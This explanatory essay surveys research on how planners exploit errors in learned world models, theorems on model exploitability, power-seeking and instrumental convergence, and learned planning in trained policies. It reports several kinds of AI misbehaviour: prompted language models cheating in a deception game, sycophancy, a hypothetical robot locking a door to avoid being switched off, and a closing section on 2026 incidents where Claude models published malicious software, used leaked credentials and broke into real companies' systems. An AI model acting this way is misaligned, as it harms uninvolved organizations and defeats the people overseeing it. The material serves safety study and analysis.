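Tian and colleagues found that adversarial plans were hard to detect from the predicted future. On problems that the cross-entropy method had already solved, they tested how well several measures separated later plans that still worked from those that had become adversarial. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other measures of unfamiliarity scored 0.56 and 0.63.

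These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal. The goal is an ordinary scene, so the predicted end state looks ordinary whether the plan works or exploits an error in the world model. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image. In all 82 cases on Wall and Cube where the researchers could compare a failing final plan with an earlier plan that worked, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

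The actions were slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63, and limiting actions to that range cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the same limit left the rate at 16%, because most adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions fit the future that the model predicts for them:

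1. The world model predicts the latent states that a candidate plan will lead to.
2. A small network looks at each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action that would lead from the first to the second. It learned to do this from real recordings.
3. The planner compares each estimate with the total of the planned actions in that block. The average squared difference is the plan's residual, $r$.
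4. The planner adds the residual to the predicted cost $\hat c$ and ranks candidates by
$$\hat c+\lambda r.$$
5. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones near them, and repeats the process.

The weight $\lambda$ adjusts in every round to keep the two terms on comparable scales. Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a residual of 1, and an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a residual of 5. Without the residual term, the planner picks the adversarial plan. With $\lambda$ at 1, the totals are 4 and 6, so it picks the working plan. Any $\lambda$ above 0.5 would give the same result. The residual doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan, as long as it moves working plans up the ranking.

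The network estimates a total because two states five actions apart don't reveal the individual actions. For example, stepping left and then right leads to the same place as stepping right and then left. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already proposed a check of this kind based on individual actions. In Tian and colleagues' tests, comparing individual actions raised success on Wall from 39% to 64%, while comparing totals raised it to 76%.

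The table shows the seven combinations with high adversarial rates. Success is for the final plan, without replanning.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
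| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. Simpler remedies helped the cross-entropy method less on Wall with DINO-WM. Stopping the search at its best round gave 56%, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed gave 61%.

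For planners with low adversarial rates, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. Replanning can also make the check less necessary. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before plans start to get worse, and lets the agent plan again. Success after two plans was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

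The check compares actions with movement, so it would probably miss the delivery robot's mistake. If the world model predicts the robot's path correctly but wrongly predicts that the vase won't break, the actions still fit the predicted path and the residual stays small.

### Smaller gaps and other remedies

Some planners show little sign of exploiting their world model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, probably because its rollouts were short and it replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a planner that follows gradients with planners that sample, and found no evidence that the gradient planner exploited its model more. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step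 rollouts and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step rollouts. The researchers expected some overestimation because they had trained the critic to estimate on the high side.

According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), the possible overestimate depends on the length of the rollouts and on the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. Designers can therefore limit the model's use to situations where its estimated uncertainty is low, although that estimate is only a proxy for the model's actual error.

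Designers can also retrain the model on situations that planning reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this, using a simulator to correct the states along planned trajectories. It also trains the model on expert trajectories altered to increase the model's error.

### When a world model must reverse a ranking

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, asked when a world model's errors can change which policy looks better. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average if the world works as model $T$ predicts, and let $T'$ be how the world really works. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

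$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The delivery robot's model is exploitable because it ranks reversing into the vase above the detour, while the true ranking is the opposite.

Their main theorem applies to policies that give each action a probability, and so can change by tiny amounts. If a set contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly, the model must reverse the true ranking of at least two policies in the set, unless the model and the world rank all the policies identically, or either the model or the world gives every policy the same value.

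The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in the world, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy in the set, value in the model and value in the world always increase in the same directions, and the proof shows that the two rankings must then be identical.

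The theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies, so restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. However, the theorem doesn't imply that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it.

In *reward hacking*, the world stays the same, but a policy that looks better by the written objective is worse by the intended one. Changing the objective affects only how policies are scored, while changing the world model also affects which states each policy is expected to reach. An earlier proof that reward hacking is almost unavoidable therefore did not apply to changes in the world model. The new theorem covers both reward hacking and the corresponding problem with world models.

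The two problems differ when an agent has only a short list of policies to choose from. Earlier researchers found conditions under which two different objectives never reverse each other's rankings on such a list. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no similar conditions for world models.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also asked how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. They count a reversal only if the model and the world each prefer their own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest amount by which it misjudges the probability of any next-step outcome, for any state and action. The *safe horizon* is

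$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the model's probabilities are never off by more than 1 percentage point, so $\delta$ is 0.01. Then

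$$H=\frac{2+\sqrt{0+400}}{2}=11.$$

The agent can safely look about 11 steps ahead, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.91. For a safe horizon of 101 steps, $\delta$ would have to fall to 0.0001. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, which would require $\delta$ to be about 1 in 110,000. Even if the tolerance grew in proportion to the horizon, $\delta$ could be at most about 1 in 3,300.

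Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an example with two actions to show that the formula can't be improved in general. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance per step of trapping the agent in a state with no reward. The world model swaps the two actions, so its probabilities are off by only 1 percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the agent loses 1 by trusting the model. With an effective horizon of 100, it loses about 50.

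Most models do better than this worst case. In two other examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. The theorem also applies only to worlds with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most models of real robots.

Because $\delta$ is the model's worst error, a low average error on recordings is not enough to apply the theorem. If the model assigns probability 1 to one outcome in a situation where another always occurs, $\delta$ is 1. With $\varepsilon$ still at 1, the safe horizon is then only 2 steps, even if every other prediction is perfect.

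### Why experience may not correct the model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that an agent can keep learning without discovering its model's mistakes, and settle into misaligned behaviour that is rational given its beliefs. They assume that the environment doesn't change and that the agent can represent only a limited set of world models, which is *misspecified* if none of them matches reality. The agent adopts whichever model best fits the results of its own actions, then takes the action that this model predicts will score best. The approach comes from economics, where *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews how agents learn when their model of the world is wrong.

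One of their examples is sycophancy, in which an AI system agrees with users who are wrong. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honest correction with probability $p_H$. The agent's model has only one number, $\theta$. It predicts that agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a world where users usually approve of both. If the agent agrees a share $\pi_S$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

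$$\theta^*=\pi_S\,p_S+(1-\pi_S)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users approve of honesty 80% of the time and agreement 60% of the time. An agent that maximizes approval with a correct model would be honest. But suppose the agent's model wrongly assumes that the two approval rates add up to 100%. If the agent always agrees, it sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it sees 80% approval, concludes that agreement would get only 20%, and stays honest. Both behaviours are stable, and the agent will favour agreement if it has agreed more than 75% of the time in the past.

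If users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, only honesty can last. If they approve of each less than half the time, neither behaviour earns enough approval for the agent to keep it, so the agent switches back and forth.

Another example is deception. Honesty is worth 10, while exploiting a security flaw is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches the agent. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the agent can't believe that this chance is above 10%. Even if people catch it every time, its estimate rises only to 10%, so cheating still seems to be worth 80. An agent that can't believe the chance is below 90% never cheats. If an agent's possible beliefs lie on both sides of 45%, honesty can be stable. But an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk, and it may later become optimistic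 enough to cheat.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the deception game, they used prompts to make the models overconfident, pessimistic or conflicted. Each run had 50 steps, and the models could see the last 10 results. The overconfident models cheated almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never cheated, even when there was no risk. The conflicted ones cheated less as the risk rose, but often kept cheating when it was above 45%.

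These experiments show that language models can keep acting on a belief from their prompt despite evidence against it. The researchers supplied the beliefs and never changed the models' weights, so the experiments don't show that training gives models such beliefs. The sycophancy result also depends on the one-number model. An agent with separate estimates for honesty and agreement could learn that honesty wins more approval if it tried both.

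### Approving plans from predictions

When a robot covers a camera with a photograph, the predicted video is misleading, but the latent state may still contain the truth. An adversarial plan is harder to catch because the model itself wrongly predicts success. Better decoders and more camera views would show the same false success, as would a reporter that faithfully translated the latent state into words. Wang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

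A person comparing an earlier plan that worked on Wall with a final plan that failed would have had little reason to prefer the earlier one, because both predictions looked realistic and the failing plan scored better. Hansen and Wang (2026) observe in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that generated rollouts often stay visually fluent while drifting from how the world behaves. They suspect that this happens mostly where training data is sparse.

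Formal checks can fail for the same reason. Xu and colleagues criticize a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to verify an AI system's behaviour against a world model and a safety specification. If the world model is wrong, a policy can pass verification and still be catastrophic in reality.

Before people rely on predictions to approve plans, they can test the planner on about 50 practice problems, executing its plans after every round of search, as Tian and colleagues suggest. This shows how often the search abandons good plans for bad ones, but it requires a simulator or a place where failures do no harm. People can also approve only the first few steps of a plan, then compare the result with the prediction before approving more. Like replanning, this can't undo damage if the first few steps break the vase.

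## Why are explicit planners seen as the classic dangerous optimizer?

People who worry that advanced AI will seize power often have an explicit planner in mind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A planner searches widely, so it can find plans that its designers never considered.
2. It is indifferent to whatever its objective omits, so it will accept any amount of harm there for a slightly better score.
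3. Many different objectives favour the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
4. A strong enough planner will therefore seek power at people's expense, unless its objective is very nearly right.

The third premise is *instrumental convergence*, as with the delivery robot that could gain by keeping people away from its switch. Suppose the robot minimizes expected delivery time, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way and delay the delivery by 100 seconds. This risk adds 10 seconds to the expected time. If the robot can keep everyone out by spending 3 seconds locking the hallway door, doing so reduces the expected time by 7 seconds. A weaker planner that never considered the door would leave it open.

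### Drives, goals and small targets

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also copy itself onto other machines, take resources, and protect its objective from changes.

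Omohundro expected other kinds of powerful AI to turn into something like explicit planners. He thought a self-improving system would remove inconsistencies in its preferences and end up maximizing a clearly written objective. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ever being better off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all.

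Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. Explicit planners make the thesis easy to picture, because designers can replace the objective without changing the world model or the search. Bostrom also argues that most final goals give an agent reasons to survive, keep its goals, become smarter, improve its technology and acquire resources.

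Even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them, then keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. Each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded, so it never stops unless checking has some downside. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources or that faces equally powerful rivals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, as calling existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

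Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. A planner that finds the best of 9,000 plans hits a target of 1 in 9,000. This measure doesn't depend on whether the target is good, so a planner with the wrong objective can be just as powerful as one with the right one.

### Searching and steering

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching.

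Every explicit planner fits this definition, and a trained network that plans internally would too. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such systems will take extreme actions their designers did not intend. They assume that a system that searches will pursue a coherent goal, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing one.

Abram Demski's post *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds that the definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers only one kind of optimization. In *selection*, a process can try many options, evaluate each one, and output the best. In *control*, a process gets only one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, and it may track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing any plans. Such a missile is plainly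 dangerous, but it is not an optimizer under their definition.

A chess program combines control and selection. It has to play each game well from beginning to end, which is control, but it selects each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski considers search the best known way to build a powerful controller, though he suspects that systems become agent-like before they reach that stage.

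An explicit planner can therefore be good at selection and bad at control, as Tian and colleagues found when longer searches produced worse plans. A planner that mostly exploits errors in its own world model would be bad at gaining power over people, because that requires control. The argument that explicit planners are dangerous applies to those with strong search and predictions good enough to make that search effective.

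### Counting objectives

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the third premise into a theorem. A small decision tree shows the idea. A robot can switch itself off, or it can stay on and then settle in either the hallway or the storeroom:

```
                ┌─ switch off ───→ Off
Robot chooses ──┤
                └─ stay on ──┬───→ Hallway
                             └───→ Storeroom
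```

Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off | Hallway | Storeroom | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six possible reward orders. Whenever "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either room's makes staying on best. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

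The theorem applies the same kind of swap to larger worlds. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, an optimal agent prefers the larger set for at least half of the ways to shuffle any reward function, leaving aside ties. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. Since being off is usually a single outcome that an agent can't leave, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

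They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from $s$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can't change, and converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. The junction between the two rooms has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

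A move that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a world where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

The tendency also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When $\gamma$ is 0, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being at the junction, and each is equally likely to be higher. A planner with a short horizon and no critic may therefore have little reason to protect its future options.

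### Decision procedures that are easy to re-aim

The theorem covers only optimal agents in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as changing a setting, such as the reward function, can easily redirect its choices.

They call a procedure *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if rearranging the settings that lead to $A$ produces settings that lead to $B$. If each setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then

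$$N_B \ge n\,N_A,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the settings that favour each set.

One example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five possible actions. A procedure that picks the action with the highest reward is retargetable, because for every reward function that makes "down" the best action, swapping rewards between actions produces four others that each make a different action best. A procedure that always picks "down" is not retargetable. A procedure that picks at random also meets the definition, because it picks something other than "down" 80% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that retargetable procedures tend towards larger sets of outcomes, but not that they have goals.

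An agent's retargetability also depends on its ability. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't get out of the game's first room, so changing the reward for items could not send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms, including planners that reliably find high-scoring outcomes, will generally be more retargetable. This is a reason to single out explicit planners, since designers build them to have a replaceable objective.

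### What "most objectives" leaves out

Neither theorem shows how likely people are to build an agent that seeks power, because both count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, and designers don't choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that it may be hard to specify an objective without bad incentives.

They also apply their theorem to a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so they suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break it straight away. But the delivery robot, whose objective has no vase term, still breaks it, which shows that a tendency that holds for most objectives can fail for the one its designers wrote.

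The count also depends on which outcomes the objective treats as different. If it treats being off while standing, folded or lying down as three separate outcomes, and there are two outcomes with the robot on, then switching off is best under 60% of the possible rankings of these five outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge the objection, familiar from the debate on wireheading, that trained systems may not optimize their reward. With an explicit planner, people can ask whether its particular objective favours staying on, as the delivery robot's does, so they don't need to rely on counts of how many objectives do.

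Turner later wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that he worried about people turning AI systems into agents and telling them to complete large projects. But he saw no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without being prompted to carry out a large-scale task.

### From useful to catastrophic

More recent replies concern how much instrumental convergence can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank every pair of options. For example, if a robot has to choose between a key to a workshop and a key to a library, which key gives it more power depends on its goal.

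Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about whatever outcome it likes best, so people don't need to know its goal to predict that it would want such power.

The stronger a planner is, the more valuable cooperation must be for the planner to prefer it to taking control. Suppose the planner's favourite outcome has value 1 and its worst has value 0, and an attempt to take control brings the favourite outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The attempt has an expected value of $p$, so the planner prefers to cooperate only if cooperating is worth more than $p$. That threshold is 0.1 for a weak planner with a 10% chance of success and 0.99 for a planner with a 99% chance. An objective that strongly penalizes taking control would change this result, because a successful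 attempt would no longer bring about the planner's favourite outcome.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

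His example shows that usefulness alone doesn't lead to ruthless behaviour, but the bank is safe only because Thorstad has those other values. An explicit planner has only the values in its objective, so the dispute about planners is about how much the objective omits and how serious those omissions are.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have such crude objectives. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But an explicit planner could have the same moral knowledge in its world model without using it to score plans. Designers could have a language model score the predicted outcomes, but the planner might then find outcomes that the language model overrates.

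### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) treats the replaceable objective as an opportunity for alignment. His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a trained AI has learned concepts close to the ones people care about and contains a general search process with a replaceable target. With good enough tools for interpreting the network, people would find the search process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, then make that concept the search's target.

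Designers of an explicit planner already know where the search is and what sets its target. They still have to find the right concept in the latent state, and they face the difficulties that come with probes and changing world models. *The pointer resolution problem* adds the objection that even if the AI has the concept, its version may be very fuzzy.

Commenters on Wentworth's post also doubted that a capable search would be so easy to redirect. One pointed out that the chess program Stockfish relies on shortcuts that work only for winning. If its goal were changed to getting as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging positions would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing. Another argued that if a system considers only ten plans, most of the work is choosing those ten, and a new target may not change how the system chooses them.

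Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful guide whatever the destination. Some parts of an explicit planner, such as a world model and the cross-entropy method, can work with a new objective, but others, such as a critic trained on the old rewards, can't. Given a new objective, Bakshi and Bose's planner would also keep proposing variations on the behaviour it had learned to imitate.

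Wentworth's hope is compatible with the theorems because they describe what happens across all the settings, while Wentworth proposes choosing one deliberately. In the example with 99 rooms, only 1% of the orders favour switching off, but designers who want the robot to switch off need only one of them. Parts that work only for one goal weaken both claims, because they make a system harder to redirect towards good or bad goals.

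Both claims also leave little room for error when the planner is very capable. Wentworth says that aiming a superintelligence at "not-quite-the-right-target" would mean "game over", and he considers his own strategy too fragile for such a system. He expects that people will need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system becomes capable.

Whether people can retarget a running planner depends on how it treats changes to its objective. Omohundro's chess robot would resist them. A cross-entropy planner with a fixed cost function would not, but its plans can still favor preventing shutdown. If people have to switch the delivery robot off to install a new objective, a robot that locks the hallway door also keeps them from correcting it.

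## Are systems without an explicit planner any safer?

Training a policy instead of building in a planner avoids explicit search, but it might not make a system safer. The policy might learn to plan anyway, and one that doesn't plan might still do the harmful things people fear from planners.

### Plans inside trained policies

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box in a corner is stuck, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from 250 million steps of trial and error. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, only a memory that it updates three times before each move.

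The memory has three layers, each laid out like the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers per square. The researchers trained one probe to predict from a square's numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Across the whole board, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

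These routes developed before the agent moved. The network extended them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes became more accurate.

To test whether the routes controlled the agent's behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long walk, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers then edited its memory by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long walk in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. It solved the level by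 the long push in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits.

Other Sokoban networks show similar behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports plans that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network had also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes connections in a Sokoban network that encode how each action changes a position and are part of a world model that nobody designed.

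Earlier evidence came from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Information about future moves also strongly affected which move the network chose. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this look-ahead up to seven moves and found that it varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

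The evidence from language models is more mixed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes before it starts a line of verse, and that changing these representations changes how the line ends. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, solved the same task by improvising. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that planning increased with size in one family of models, though even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. A plan that can be decoded from a model may also have no effect on its output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode future rhymes in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

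These results show that training can produce planning in a system without an explicit planner, but not that it always does. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A theorem about hidden world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach many different goals must contain a world model, however its designers built or trained it. The agent in their theorem receives a goal, such as either repairing a machine in several steps or fetching an engineer. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to complete in sequence. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability $p$, an agent with *failure rate* $\delta$ reaches it with probability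 at least $(1-\delta)p$.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent observes them fully.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of an action's results don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
- The limit on failure holds for all goals up to some depth $n$ greater than 1, although the proof needs only a small subset of them.

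Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door springs shut after use and sometimes sticks. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or more than 60 times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely one. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 60 and finding where the agent switches goals.

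For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 101, the estimated probability that a door opens is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth if the door opens half the time. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be 1.5 percentage points, so the recovered model may miss the event entirely. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without learning about rare accidents. The theorem also doesn't cover a world where a vase can break for good, because the agent could not return to a state where the vase is intact.

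Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and worlds they can't fully observe.

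An agent that cares only about the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that behaves optimally whatever the true probabilities are, so nothing about those probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

For agents that handle long tasks, leaving out the explicit world model may therefore only hide it. Richens and colleagues see a benefit for safety, because people could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans. But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't identify the agent's objective, because people supply the goals. Working out an unknown objective from behaviour is a separate problem, and they note that solving it fully requires knowing how the agent would act in several environments.

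### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents involving Claude models. Each model had to find a secret on a machine belonging to a fictional company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

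One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository and used credentials that leaked from one of the systems that installed it. Another attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's. The other two broke into unrelated systems after their intended targets became unreachable.

Each of these agents was a language model that wrote out its reasoning, took an action, read the result and continued, with no explicit planner. In Demski's terms, this was control rather than selection, because the agent had only one path through the world and changed its approach when something failed. Claude Mythos 5 still took the kind of instrumental steps people expect from a planner, such as looking for money to pay for something its plan required. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done.

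In its first report in July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the systems were real. Stronger evidence that they were real made the model mention possible harm more often, but didn't significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

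The way Anthropic and its testing partner ran the models contributed a great deal to the incidents. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and some of the exercises had become impossible. One model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping. When Anthropic replayed another incident and let the model quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. Isolation failures don't explain every case, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

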